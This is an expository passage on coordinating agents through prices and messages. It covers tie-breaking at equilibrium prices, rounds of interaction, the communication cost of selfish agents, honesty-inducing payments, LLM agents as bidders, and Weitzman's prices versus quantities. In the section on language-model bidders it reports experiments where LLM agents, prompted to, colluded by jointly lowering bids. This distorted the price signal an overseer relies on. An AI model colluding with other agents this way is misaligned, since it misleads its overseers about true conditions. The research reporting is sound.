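In another test with separate budgets, small language models chose where three of the six agents would go, and the system used the channel 3.2 to 3.5 times less often than a simple periodic schedule. The models only picked from five prepared options, so this test is weak evidence about agents that decide for themselves what is worth saying.

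### When correct prices still fail

In the worked example, each agent has a single best reply to every price. When goods are indivisible, agents may be indifferent between several replies, and even correct prices then do not determine who takes what. Vaccari's buyers, who may all choose the same seller, have this problem. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2016) measures how severe it can be.

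In their example, n buyers each want one of n goods. Every buyer values one particular good of its own at 1, and also a popular good at 1. In the best division, each buyer takes its own good. The lowest prices that support this division are all zero, and at these prices nearly every buyer is indifferent between its own good and the popular one. If each tosses a coin, about n/2 of them choose the popular good, of which there is only one. Buyers who don't know one another's valuations can't prevent this with any tie-breaking rule. When the goods' roles are random, the number of buyers who choose the popular good exceeds the supply by (n − 1)/2 on average.

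Some ties are unavoidable at the lowest supporting prices, where many natural price-raising procedures end. If a good has a positive price and tempts no agent other than the one who receives it, its price could fall slightly and still support the division, so it was not the lowest. For a single object that two agents value at 1 and 2, the lowest price is 1, and the agent who values it at 1 is indifferent between buying it and not. A price of 1.5 would break the tie, but to set it, the overseer would have to know that one agent values the object at less than 1.5 and the other at more.

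Large pile-ups happen only when valuations match one another exactly. Hsu and colleagues call valuations generic if no selection of them can be added and subtracted, using each once, to give zero. This excludes, for example, two agents who both value good a at exactly 3 more than good b. Adding continuous random noise to the valuations makes them generic with probability 1. When valuations are generic and each buyer wants one item, demand for any good at the lowest supporting prices exceeds supply by at most one buyer, however the buyers break ties.

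The proof uses an arrow from good a to good b whenever the buyer who should get a would be just as happy with b. Following the arrows to a good gives a formula for its price in terms of the buyers' valuations. If two arrows led to the same good, its price would have two formulas, and subtracting one from the other would give a combination of valuations equal to zero. So each good has at most one arrow leading to it, and at most one extra buyer. The result also extends to a broad class of valuations for bundles of substitutes.

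One extra buyer hardly matters if there are 1,000 copies of a good, but if there is only one copy, two buyers can still try to buy it. If indifferent buyers always buy something, the loss in total value is at most twice the number of types of goods times the highest valuation, no matter how many buyers there are. With 10 types and valuations of at most 1, the total loss is at most 20.

An overseer can skip the search if it can reuse old prices. Hsu and colleagues calculate prices for one random sample of buyers and offer them to a second sample of the same size from the same population. With high probability, the new demand for each good exceeds the supply by at most a fraction α, provided that the supply is large enough. The supply required doesn't depend on the number of buyers, but it grows in proportion to the number of types of goods and to 1/α², so halving the permitted excess quadruples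 it. Total value is also guaranteed to be close to the maximum if that maximum is large enough. Neither guarantee holds if the new agents come from a different population, for example because the overseer has given them a new kind of task.

### Finding a plan and checking it

Price adjustment stops at a message that every agent accepts, and that message also proves the plan right. Segal describes verification in general as the point where such a process stops, with agents who reject a message reporting the direction in which it should change. Agents need only report "too much" or "too little" when there is one divisible resource, or a direction for each price when the goods are substitutes.

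In other problems, a rejection doesn't help the overseer decide what to try next. With 1,024 of the last section's unrelated plans, 10 bits are enough to name one that two agents both approve, but finding it can take at least 1,023 bits. Asking both agents about every plan takes 2,048 bits, so no procedure can do much better than that in the worst case. The gap between checking and finding is exponential, which is as large as Segal's earlier bound allows.

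An overseer may also need far more communication than necessary if it asks only what agents would choose at given prices. In the earlier example by Nisan and Segal, each of two agents approves more than half of all even splits of 30 items. They note that a procedure cleverer than counting finds a good split with fewer than 150 bits, while tens of millions of price questions may not be enough.

In the proof, the agents give the least helpful answers that are still consistent. At the start, each agent could approve any split. Whenever one agent names a split as its choice at some prices, the other agent rejects that split, so each answer rules out only one split for one agent. Until almost half of all splits have been named, each agent can still approve more than half of all splits, as the problem requires, without both agents approving any named split.

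The overseer can avoid this by asking an agent which bundle comes at a certain place in its ranking. Each answer reveals how many splits in a group the agent approves, so the overseer needs far fewer questions. Guessing also works if many splits satisfy both agents. When each agent approves at least two thirds of the splits, at least a third satisfy both, so an overseer who proposes splits at random needs at most three proposals on average, or six yes-or-no questions. Nisan and Segal also construct cases in which only two splits satisfy both agents, and in those cases price questions take exponentially long even on average.

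In these special cases, the overseer knows in advance that each agent approves more than half of the splits. Price questions are more useful when the overseer knows less. Blumrosen and Nisan prove in *On the computational power of demand queries* that auctions with a moderate number of price questions can replace several other natural types of question. For general valuations, these auctions also get about as close to the best division as any procedure with a moderate amount of communication.

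### How many rounds does it take?

Every round takes time, so an overseer might prefer to collect one message from each agent and then decide. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) studies how much this can worsen the outcome. Its simplest model has n agents and n items. Each agent wants any one item from a private list, and the overseer tries to satisfy as many agents as possible.

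If each agent names one random item from its list, the overseer can satisfy at least about 1/√n of the largest possible number of agents, or around 1% when n is 10,000. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no single round of short messages can do much better. Without randomness, the guarantee is close to 1/n.

One round does so badly because agents don't know which of their items others want too. Suppose 10,000 agents all accept the same 100 popular items, and each also accepts one item that nobody else wants. Giving each agent its unpopular item would satisfy everyone. But an agent that picks at random names that item with a probability of only 1/101, so about 99 agents get theirs, another 100 get a popular item, and roughly 9,800 get nothing. If the overseer then announces which items are taken, each remaining agent has only its unpopular item left to name, and a second round satisfies them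 all.

Harder cases need more rounds. For n agents and k rounds, Dobzinski and colleagues give a procedure that satisfies at least a share of the order of 1/n^(1/(k+1)). With 10,000 agents, this is about 1% for one round and 10% for three, ignoring constant factors. They also give a fast procedure based on price adjustment. All prices start at zero, and in each round every agent without an item picks at random among the items that are best for it at the current prices and names that item. Each named item goes to one of the agents that named it, and its price rises by a small step. The result is close to the best possible on average after a number of rounds proportional to log n. A standard auction, in which agents bid one at a time, can take a number of steps proportional to n.

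Dobzinski and colleagues see this as support for Hayek because they model a central planner as receiving one message from each participant, and a market as an exchange of messages over several rounds. They acknowledge that a planner allowed several rounds can imitate a market. The advantage they prove therefore comes from the repeated exchange, which an overseer can use without a market.

Later work narrowed down how many rounds an overseer needs to satisfy a fixed share, such as half, of the largest number of agents that could be satisfied. *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (2015) proves that with short messages, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log n, which is far below log n. *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) settles the question for an overseer who may ask roughly n questions per round,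 each of the form "which is the first item on this list that you would accept?" If the overseer may choose the lists at random, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to log n/log log n, and that many are enough to satisfy nearly half of the largest possible number.

Without randomness, the overseer needs about √n rounds. For a million agents, that is about 1,000 rounds instead of 5, again ignoring constant factors. The best possible guarantee for a small number of rounds k is still uncertain. Mehra and colleagues point out that each answer also reveals which items the agent would refuse (all those higher on the list), and that their procedure doesn't use this information.

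Several rounds are also necessary when agents value bundles of items, even if two bundles are never worth more together than separately. With m items, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that one round cannot guarantee much more than 1/m^(1/4) of the best total value unless the messages are exponentially long. With many rounds, messages of moderate length are enough to guarantee half of the best total value. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017) extends the lower bound to any number of rounds and finds that the number of rounds needed to divide the items well grows almost as fast as log m.

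## Must more be said when agents serve themselves or misjudge their abilities?

The procedures described so far work if every agent follows its instructions and knows its own valuation. But an agent with its own interests may do better by lying, and one that wants to help may still be wrong about what it can do.

One-sided reporting, in which agent 1 announces its valuation of an object and agent 2 names the recipient, stops working if agent 1 is selfish and has to pay what it announced, because agent 1 can then gain by understating its valuation. If it values the object at 3, it gains nothing by being honest, but by announcing 2 it gains 1 whenever agent 2 values the object at 1.

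A second-price auction removes this temptation by charging the winner the loser's valuation. An agent's announcement then affects whether it wins, but not what it pays. One-sided reporting doesn't reveal this price, because agent 2 says only who should get the object.

Fadel and Segal (2009) prove in *The communication cost of selfishness* that no other payment can fix the procedure. In their example, agent 1's valuation is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and agent 2's is any number from 0 to 5. The price must be the same for every winning announcement, or agent 1 would choose the cheapest one. Suppose the price is 2.5 or less, and agent 1 values the object at 3 and agent 2 at 3.5. Agent 1 should lose, but it can announce 4 and buy the object for less than 3. Now suppose the price is above 2.5, and agent 1 values the object at 2 and agent 2 at 1.5. Agent 1 should win, but it will announce 1 to avoid paying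 more than 2.

One-sided reporting takes 3 bits in this example. Fadel and Segal show that no 3-bit procedure works with selfish agents, but 5 bits are enough. They call the extra communication that selfish agents need, compared with honest ones, the "communication cost of selfishness."

Selfish agents do not always require extra communication. In the earlier example with valuations from 0 to 3, the 2-bit bisection procedure still works if agent 1 receives 1.5 whenever it loses, and agent 2 pays 0.5 for the object when agent 1 sends "low" and 2.5 when it sends "high". Agent 1 then sends "high" only if it values the object at more than 1.5, as the procedure requires.

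### How much can selfishness cost?

The answer depends on how robust the agents' honesty has to be. With ex post incentives, honesty is an agent's best choice even if it learns the others' private information, as long as the others follow the procedure. With Bayesian incentives, honesty only has to be best on average, given what the agent believes about the others. In both cases, Fadel and Segal assume that an agent's payoff is its valuation of the plan plus any payment it receives.

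If honest agents need b bits, selfish agents provably need at most 2ᵇ − 1. Instead of taking turns, each agent announces in advance what it would send at every point where it might have to speak. A b-bit conversation has at most 2ᵇ − 1 such points in total, and each takes one bit. The agents commit to their messages before hearing from one another, so they can't adapt their lies to what they hear, and their announcements reveal enough to calculate the payments. For a 20-bit conversation, the limit is just over a million bits.

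The bound applies only if some payments would make the agents honest when they report everything. For some goals, no payments can do this. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, give the example of awarding an object to the agent who values it least.

Fadel and Segal show that selfishness can exponentially increase the communication needed with Bayesian incentives. In their example, a manager wants one of k results, and an expert knows which of k actions leads to each result. The expert also has private preferences among the actions. If the expert is honest, the manager names the result it wants and the expert names the action. With 1,024 actions, this takes 20 bits.

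A selfish expert who knows the manager's goal will name whichever action it likes best. The manager can't tie the payment to the result, because it sees the result too late. The manager also can't offset the expert's preferences with payments for particular actions, because these preferences can take infinitely many values and the expert can't describe them exactly in a finite message.

The expert has no reason to lie if it must report its whole list of actions and results before it learns the goal. All goals are equally likely, so every list it could report gives each action the same chance of being chosen. But reporting the list takes about 8,770 bits, and the manager needs 10 more to name the action. Fadel and Segal prove that keeping the expert honest always takes more than 400 bits. This minimum grows in proportion to k, while honest agents need only about 2 log₂ k bits.

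Secrecy works here because the expert can't guess the goal. If it knew the overseer was much more likely to want one result than the others, it could list its favourite action for that result. Even under the example's assumptions, the expert is only indifferent between honesty and lying.

With ex post incentives, there is no need to hide anything, and the extra communication serves only to calculate payments. Fadel and Segal did not know whether calculating payments could also require exponentially more communication. Rubinstein and colleagues and, independently, Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, proved on the same day that it can.

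A version of Rubinstein and colleagues' example has 1,001 plans in a row. Agent 2 holds a string of 1,000 bits and doesn't care which plan is chosen. Agent 1 can accept only two neighbouring plans, i and i + 1, and the right choice between them may depend on bit i of agent 2's string. Agent 1 has 4,000 possible valuations, so it can report its valuation in 12 bits, and agent 2 can then choose the plan with 1 more bit.

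To keep agent 1 honest, the overseer must pay it almost exactly 2ⁱ more for plan i than for plan i + 1 if bit i is 1, and almost the same for both plans if bit i is 0. The difference between the payments for the first and last plans then encodes the entire string. At least one of these two payments must therefore have 2⁵⁰⁰ or more possible values, so any procedure needs at least 500 bits instead of 13.

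The example depends on very large valuations. Fadel and Segal had already shown that for two agents whose valuations have γ binary digits, payments add at most 2(γ + 1) bits, or 22 bits when γ = 10. With three agents, Dobzinski and Ron find an exponential increase in communication even when the payments themselves are short. Agent 1's payment depends on whether there is any position where the other two agents' long strings both have a 1, whereas choosing the plan requires checking only one position.

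Random payments can avoid much of this extra communication when an agent's private information is a single number and the agent cares only about its average payment. Suppose an agent values an object at 8 and would have won it with any valuation above 5, so it should pay 5. The overseer picks a random number between 0 and 8 and runs the procedure again with that number as the agent's valuation. If the agent would still win, it pays nothing, and otherwise it pays 8. The agent therefore pays 8 with probability 5/8, or 5 on average, and the overseer needs only one additional run.

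The increase in communication due to selfishness can be even larger when measured by average length. With honest agents, Fadel and Segal's bisection procedure finds the higher of two random valuations with fewer than 4 bits on average, however many digits the valuations have. With ex post incentives, the agents must reveal at least one valuation exactly in a fixed share of cases, so the average grows without limit as the number of digits increases.

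An overseer might accept a less valuable plan to save communication, but agents' selfishness can limit this saving too. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) studies three agents dividing m items. Each agent either wants one particular bundle or never values two bundles more together than separately. If the agents are honest, a procedure can guarantee half of the best total value with communication that grows only as a power of m. Any procedure without randomness that gives agents ex post incentives to be honest needs exponentially long messages to guarantee more than about 36.6% of the best total value.

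The figure comes from a dilemma over the price p of the bundle one agent wants. The other two agents could create value c with all the items, but the overseer can't quickly find out whether they could still do so without that bundle.

- If the first agent is barely willing to pay p and the remaining items turn out to be nearly worthless to the others, the total is about p, although c was possible.
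- If it is barely unwilling and the remaining items would have been enough, the others reach only about c/2 without very long messages, although about c + p was possible.

Raising the price p improves the guarantee p/c but worsens the guarantee (c/2)/(c + p). The two are equal when p is about 0.366c.

### Who sets the prices?

The message of N(L − 1) numbers that proves a division of L goods among N agents efficient comes from an all-knowing announcer. If self-interested agents write the message themselves, none of them should be able to choose the prices it faces. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, show that the smallest message space that leads such agents to the competitive division has roughly

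N(L − 1) + L/(N − 1)

dimensions. With 10 goods, this adds 5 numbers to 27 for 3 agents and 1 number to 99 for 11 agents. For 1,000 agents, the formula adds only about a hundredth of a number to 9,000.

This result concerns Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own message while the others keep theirs. It also assumes that the agents know one another's preferences but the overseer does not. Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, shows that under the same assumption, agents can often communicate far less if they send their messages in several stages.

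In Segal's procedure, three agents name a plan, and any agent may challenge it by proposing an alternative. Up to three others then say whose budget sets contain the alternative. The possibility of a challenge keeps the agents from naming a wrong plan, but each run reveals only whether one alternative is in the budget sets. With at least three agents and X unrelated plans, finding an efficient plan takes about 5 log₂ X + 4N log₂ N bits. A single-stage procedure needs about X log₂ N, because its messages must describe complete budget sets. For 4 agents and about a million plans, that is 132 bits compared with about 2 million.

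Segal concludes that overseers need supporting prices because information is scattered, not because agents are selfish. Selfish agents who know one another's preferences need not reveal such prices.

### Paying agents for one another's success

Segal credits the economist Stefan Reichelstein with a general way to make agents honest when the goal is the highest total value. The agents run a procedure that finds the best plan, and then each reports how much that plan is worth to it. The overseer pays each agent the sum of the others' reported values. An agent's own value plus its payment then equals the total value, so selfish agents behave like a team with a common goal.

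Suppose agent 1 values an object at 3 and agent 2 values it at 2. If agent 1 is honest, it gets the object and ends up with 3. If it announces a value of 1, agent 2 gets the object and reports a value of 2, so agent 1 receives a payment of only 2.

The extra communication is one report per agent. For 1,000 agents with 10-bit valuations, that is 10,000 bits, no matter how long the original procedure was. If valuations need many more bits, these reports can be very long. Dobzinski and Ron construct an auction in which agents can find the best division by exchanging k bits, but calculating payments that keep them honest requires exchanging a number of bits exponential in k.

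The procedure must find the best plan exactly. Otherwise, an agent may be able to raise the total, and therefore its own payoff, by disobeying, and several agents doing so at once could make the plan worse. Segal notes that the payments still provide Bayesian incentives if no other procedure with the same communication limit achieves a higher total on average.

The agents must also report their values truthfully at the end. An agent's final report changes only what the others receive, so the agent gains nothing by lying or by being honest. If two agents agree to exaggerate, however, both receive more.

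Finally, the agents must value the payments, and the overseer must be able to afford them. With N agents, the payments add up to N − 1 times the total value of the plan. The overseer can recover some of this money by charging each agent a fee that doesn't depend on the agent's own messages. If the agents are AI models and the payments are numerical rewards used in training, large payments cost the overseer nothing, but they help only if training makes the models act to increase them.

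With Bayesian incentives, an efficient goal requires no extra communication. Suppose agent 2's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Agent 1 announces r and pays r/2 if it wins, which is the average of the valuations below r. If its true valuation is v, it expects to gain r(v − r/2), which is highest when r = v. One-sided reporting therefore works again, but only if agent 1 knows nothing more about agent 2's valuation. If agent 1 valued the object at 0.3 and learned that agent 2 valued it at 0.5, it could announce 0.51 and buy the object for about 0.26.

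All these payments work only if each agent can judge its own value without the others' information. Fadel and Segal give an example where this condition fails. A used car is worth slightly more to a buyer who is a mechanic than to its owner, and slightly less to any other buyer. An honest buyer can determine who should have the car with 1 bit, by saying whether it is a mechanic. To keep a selfish buyer honest, the price must be very close to the owner's valuation, so the owner must reveal that valuation. The smaller the gap between the car's value to a mechanic and its value to other buyers, the more digits the owner must send, with no upper limit.

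### Language models as bidders

Payments can give an agent a reason to report what it knows, but they can't correct its mistaken beliefs. Experiments with language models need to separate lying from misjudgment, because an agent that overestimates its ability can send the same bid as one that lies about it.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, told each agent how much it valued a resource, so it had nothing to misjudge. The agents all ran on Google's Gemini Pro and shared the resource in proportion to their payments, as in Kelly's scheme for networks. If agents account for how their own payments affect the price, this scheme can lose up to a quarter of the possible value.

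When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled near the Nash equilibrium. In an example where two agents shared one unit of a resource worth 2 per unit, each bid 0.5 and made a profit of 0.5. Another prompt explained that they would all gain by lowering their bids together, and suggested signalling cooperation and punishing agents who bid high. In one run, one agent lowered its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half of the resource, but its profit would rise to 0.9.

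The total payment, and with it the price, would then fall by 80% although the resource was no less scarce. An overseer who used the price to measure scarcity would underestimate it, even though every agent knew its valuation perfectly. The experiment shows that the model can follow a suggestion to collude, but not how often it would collude without one.

With more than two agents, cooperation continued when they could see one another's bids, but they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome when they saw only the total. The total was enough for each agent to calculate its profit, since it knew its own bid. Yao and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

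Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested self-knowledge instead. They gave six language models 93 real software problems and asked them to estimate, for each one, their chance of solving it in a single attempt and the number of tokens (small pieces of text) they would use. The models had nothing to gain from a false answer. Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated each model's bid from its estimates, so the models could not bid strategically.

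| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| **GPT-5.2-pro** | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
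| **GPT-5-mini** | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of problems, but Gemini won nearly 16 times as many auctions. In each auction, a single model bid against a random maximum price between $0 and $1. If it won, it received that price for solving the problem or paid a $2 penalty for failing. Ignoring token costs, a model with success probability p breaks even at a bid of 2(1 − p)/p dollars. This is $0.15 at Gemini's average stated probability and $1.16 at GPT-5.2's, which is too high to win. At their actual success rate, both would have bid $0.48.

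These auctions reward honest bids, but GPT-5.2 still earned only $0.006 per problem. It would have earned $0.385 if it had known which problems it could solve. Some of the errors may have come from the test conditions, because the models made their estimates from the problem and the commands for checking a solution, but could also run tests and revise their work during the attempts.

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its results on the other problems. The average stated probability rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Yet average profit hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per problem. To bid well, a model must predict which problems it can solve, and it can't do that from its average success rate.

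In a separate test with 50 problems, the same six models submitted their own bids. Under this market, they solved 29 problems in one run and 23 in another. When a language model assigned the work centrally, they solved 27. The two market runs differ from each other by more than either differs from central assignment, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a small neural network that learns from past profits how much to bid, rather than relying on language models to judge their own value. The winning agent buys the unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. Whoever completes the task receives the final reward, and the resale prices pass part of it back to the agents who did the earlier work.

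In most of the tests, the winner pays its own bid, so it profits only if it bids less than the task is worth to it. With several competing buyers, these low bids did little harm. But when a simulated translation task had only one possible buyer at some steps, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing. Agents earlier in the chain could no longer cover their costs, and the market collapsed. Two of the four learning methods worked with two competitors per step, and all four methods worked with four competitors.

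In a news research task, agents with access to different document collections gathered evidence, and another agent wrote the answer. The table compares markets that used a small Gemini model to a single agent that controlled the whole process.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per task, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent, small model** | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| **Single agent, larger model** | 78.8% | 1.060 |
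| **Market, best learning method** | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| **Market, another learning method** | 40.0% | 0.053 |

The two markets used the same language model. Gemp and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a learning method that kept bids too low as competition increased. The better market came close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost, but it was not fully decentralised. A central language model read each unfinished task and rated every agent's relevance from 0 to 10, and the bidding networks used these ratings to bid. Producing the ratings accounted for almost half of the market's cost, and they gave the agents much of the knowledge about their own usefulness that the models in MarketBench lacked.

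## When should the overseer set a price, and when a limit?

An overseer may have to choose one signal before anyone knows what the work will cost. For example, an overseer that wants a factory to pollute less can charge a price for each tonne emitted or set a limit on emissions. Both define a budget set, but they lead to different results when costs turn out higher or lower than expected. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out which is better when the overseer cannot change its choice for a while.

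If the overseer knew all the costs and benefits, it would not matter whether it set a price or a limit. It could find the cut at which one more tonne costs as much as it is worth, and either order that cut or announce the matching price. Without that knowledge, the ideal signal would be a schedule of what to do in every possible state. Weitzman considers such schedules too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand, so he compares the best single price with the best single limit.

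### Deriving the advantage of a price

Let x be the number of tonnes the factory cuts beyond what the best limit requires, so x is negative if it cuts less. Near x = 0, one more tonne of cutting has

marginal benefit = m + β + B''x
marginal cost = m + α + C''x.

Here m is the expected benefit of the last required tonne. It equals that tonne's expected cost, because otherwise a different limit would be better. B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further tonne cut prevents less harm than the one before. C'' is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because the factory makes the cheapest cuts first. The surprises α and β average zero and are independent. The factory discovers α, whose variance σ² measures how uncertain the overseer is about costs.

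Under the limit, x is 0 whatever the costs are. The best price is m, and the factory then cuts until its marginal cost equals m, which gives x = −α/C''. Moving from 0 to x changes benefits minus costs by

(β − α)x + (B'' − C'')x²/2.

After substituting −α/C'' for x and averaging, the term with αβ disappears and α² becomes σ². The average advantage of the price over the limit is therefore

Δ = σ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²).

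The price works better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the limit works better if marginal cost is less steep. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because the factory does not respond to it under either a price or a limit.

For example, let C'' = 2 and m = 10, with α equally likely to be 2 or −2, so that σ² = 4. At a price of 10, when costs are high, the factory cuts one tonne less than the limit would require, and when they are low, it cuts one tonne more.

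| | B'' = −1 | B'' = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| **High costs: cost saved by cutting a tonne less** | 11 | 11 |
| **High costs: benefit lost** | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| **Low costs: cost of cutting a tonne more** | 9 | 9 |
| **Low costs: benefit gained** | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| **Advantage of the price (Δ)** | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The price lets the factory use what it knows about its costs, but the factory ignores how the harm per tonne changes as it emits more. When costs are high, the best response is to cut 2/3 of a tonne less if B'' = −1, and only 2/7 of a tonne less if B'' = −5. The factory cuts a full tonne less under the price and doesn't change its cut under the limit, so the price comes closer to the best response when B'' = −1 and the limit comes closer when B'' = −5.

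A price can also fail much more badly than a limit. If marginal cost is almost flat, a small surprise causes a huge change in output under a price, and the price's disadvantage grows without bound as C'' approaches zero. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, because some could fly more cheaply than others, but offering a price risks getting too few planes. He sees the same danger within large organisations. If a factory runs short of a specialised ball bearing, the machines and materials waiting for it stand idle, so the benefit falls steeply just below the planned amount.

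### One price for many agents

With many agents, a single price has the added advantage of shifting more of the work to those with low costs, because each agent works until its marginal cost equals the price. Fixed individual limits can't adapt in this way.

Weitzman considers n similar agents doing the same kind of work. Let ρ be the correlation between their cost surprises, which is 1 if all costs rise and fall together and 0 if they are independent. He holds the slope of the group's total cost fixed at C'', so that adding agents doesn't change the size of the task. The advantage of one price over separate fixed limits is then

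Δₙ = σ²/(2C'') + [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] × σ²B''/(2C''²).

The second term is the loss from an uncertain total. It shrinks as n grows, because independent surprises partly cancel out. The table uses B'' = −5, the case in which the limit did better.

| Agents | Δₙ with independent costs (ρ = 0) | Δₙ with partly shared costs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **2** | −0.25 | −0.88 |
| **3** | 0.17 | −0.67 |
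| **10** | 0.75 | −0.38 |

A price works better than limits when the agents' costs are independent and there are at least three agents. With a cost correlation of 0.5, limits work better for any number of agents, because a shared surprise moves every agent's output in the same direction.

Sending all agents one price also takes a shorter message than sending each a separate limit, but Weitzman calls this "a pretty thin reed" on which to rest a case for prices. The overseer needs the same information to calculate the right price as the right limits, so using a price only shortens the message.

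### Limits that agents can trade

The overseer can get the main advantage of a price and still control the total by issuing a fixed number of permits that agents can trade. Agents with high costs buy permits from those with low costs until everyone's marginal cost equals the permit price. The overseer doesn't have to set that price, but the agents must exchange messages to find it. Weitzman credits this idea to J. H. Dales and points out that trading in effect merges the agents into one, so the overseer must still choose whether to fix the total or the price.

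For ten agents with independent costs, the formulas give these gains over fixed individual limits:

| | B'' = −1 | B'' = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| **One price** | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| **Tradable total limit** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Whether a price or a limit is better still depends on the slopes, but the difference between them is now much smaller than the gain from letting agents shift work among themselves.

Trading helps only if the overseer doesn't mind who does the work. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends the comparison to goods that are not perfect substitutes and finds that fixed limits can beat tradable ones for such goods. If the goods' benefits are independent, or the goods are more useful together, tradable limits are never the best of the three options (prices, fixed limits and tradable limits). For instance, an overseer that needs both axles and wheels should not let the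 makers trade one target against the other.

Trading also works less well with a few large agents. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, models agents that know they can move the permit price. Each asks for fewer permits than it wants, to keep the price down, so their marginal costs stay unequal. Under a tax, large agents have a different reason to emit less, since each suffers part of the harm from its own emissions. More competition weakens both effects, which generally makes the tradable limit perform better relative to the tax when Weitzman's formula favours the tax.

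### Combining a price with a limit

An overseer can do better than either a price or a limit alone by sending slightly more information. In the one-factory example, it could announce the marginal benefit line as a price schedule, so that the charge per tonne rises with emissions. A straight line takes only two numbers to send. When B'' = −1, the factory would then respond to a cost surprise by exactly 2/3 of a tonne, which is worth 0.17 more on average than the price. When B'' = −5, it would respond by exactly 2/7 of a tonne, which is worth 0.29 more on average than the limit.

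When several factories face the same rising price schedule, a factory that emits more pays more for its last tonne than one that emits less, so the cheapest cuts are no longer always made first. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) calculates the best compromise for straight-line costs. The schedule should be steeper when the overseer is more uncertain about costs that all factories share, and flatter when the factories visibly differ more from one another. In a later paper, Weitzman avoided part of this problem by giving each factory its own target, along with a price and a penalty for missing the target, but this requires a separate message for each factory.

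*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) instead combines tradable licences with two prices. For example, the overseer could issue licences for 100 tonnes, charge a penalty of 12 for each tonne emitted without a licence, and pay 8 for each unused licence.

- If licences would otherwise trade at 15, agents pay the penalty instead and emit more than 100 tonnes in total.
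- If licences would otherwise trade at 5, agents leave some unused and emit less than 100 tonnes.
- If the price settles between 8 and 12, they emit exactly 100 tonnes.

The limit therefore holds unless costs are surprisingly high or low, and trading keeps marginal costs equal in all three cases. Roberts and Spence also describe a version with many types of licence, each with its own pair of prices. With more types, the steps follow the marginal harm curve more closely and the result approaches the best possible. The simple version needs only three numbers, but they are hard to choose well because, as Kennedy and colleagues point out, the overseer generally has to know how the agents' actual costs are distributed, which is much of the information it lacked.

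Karp describes another way to make the price depend on the total, a "smart tax" whose rate rises with total emissions. With a moderate number of agents, total emissions are the same as if the overseer had known the average of their private cost signals. With very many agents, the tax is impractical because nobody knows total emissions when deciding how much to emit. A "smart cap" avoids this problem by increasing the emissions allowed per certificate as the certificate's market price rises, so agents only need to know that price.

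### What changes the verdict

Weitzman's formula assumes that the overseer knows both slopes. If the overseer is unsure how strongly an agent will respond to a price, the first term of Δ, σ²B''/(2C''²), grows by a factor of 1 + δ², where δ² is the variance of the response relative to its average. The second term, σ²/(2C''), stays the same. Since B'' is negative, this uncertainty always shifts the comparison towards the limit. In the example with B'' = −1, the price's advantage falls from 0.5 to zero when δ² = 1.

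The assumption that costs and benefits vary independently matters just as much. Karp and Traeger recount an example from Robert Stavins: on sunny days, ozone pollution is harder to prevent, and it also does more harm because more people are outdoors. A price then leads factories to cut back their efforts just when those efforts are most valuable. If marginal benefit rises on average by λ for every 1 that marginal cost rises, the price wins only if

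−B''/C'' < 1 − 2λ.

In the first example, the left side is 0.5, so the limit is better once λ exceeds 0.25. If λ is above 0.5, the limit is better whatever the slopes are.

This correction may overturn the widely held view that a tax on carbon dioxide must be better than a limit. Many economists reached that view because one year's emissions barely change the harm done by an extra tonne, so marginal benefit is almost flat. Karp and Traeger point out in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (2018) that unexpected changes in the cost of cutting emissions often last. An invention that makes cutting emissions cheaper today also reduces future emissions. Less carbon then accumulates, so a tonne emitted today does less harm. Costs and harm therefore move together. The effect is stronger if new technology spreads slowly, because today's costs then fall by less than future costs. Karp and Traeger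 find that a limit is better under some plausible assumptions and a tax under others.

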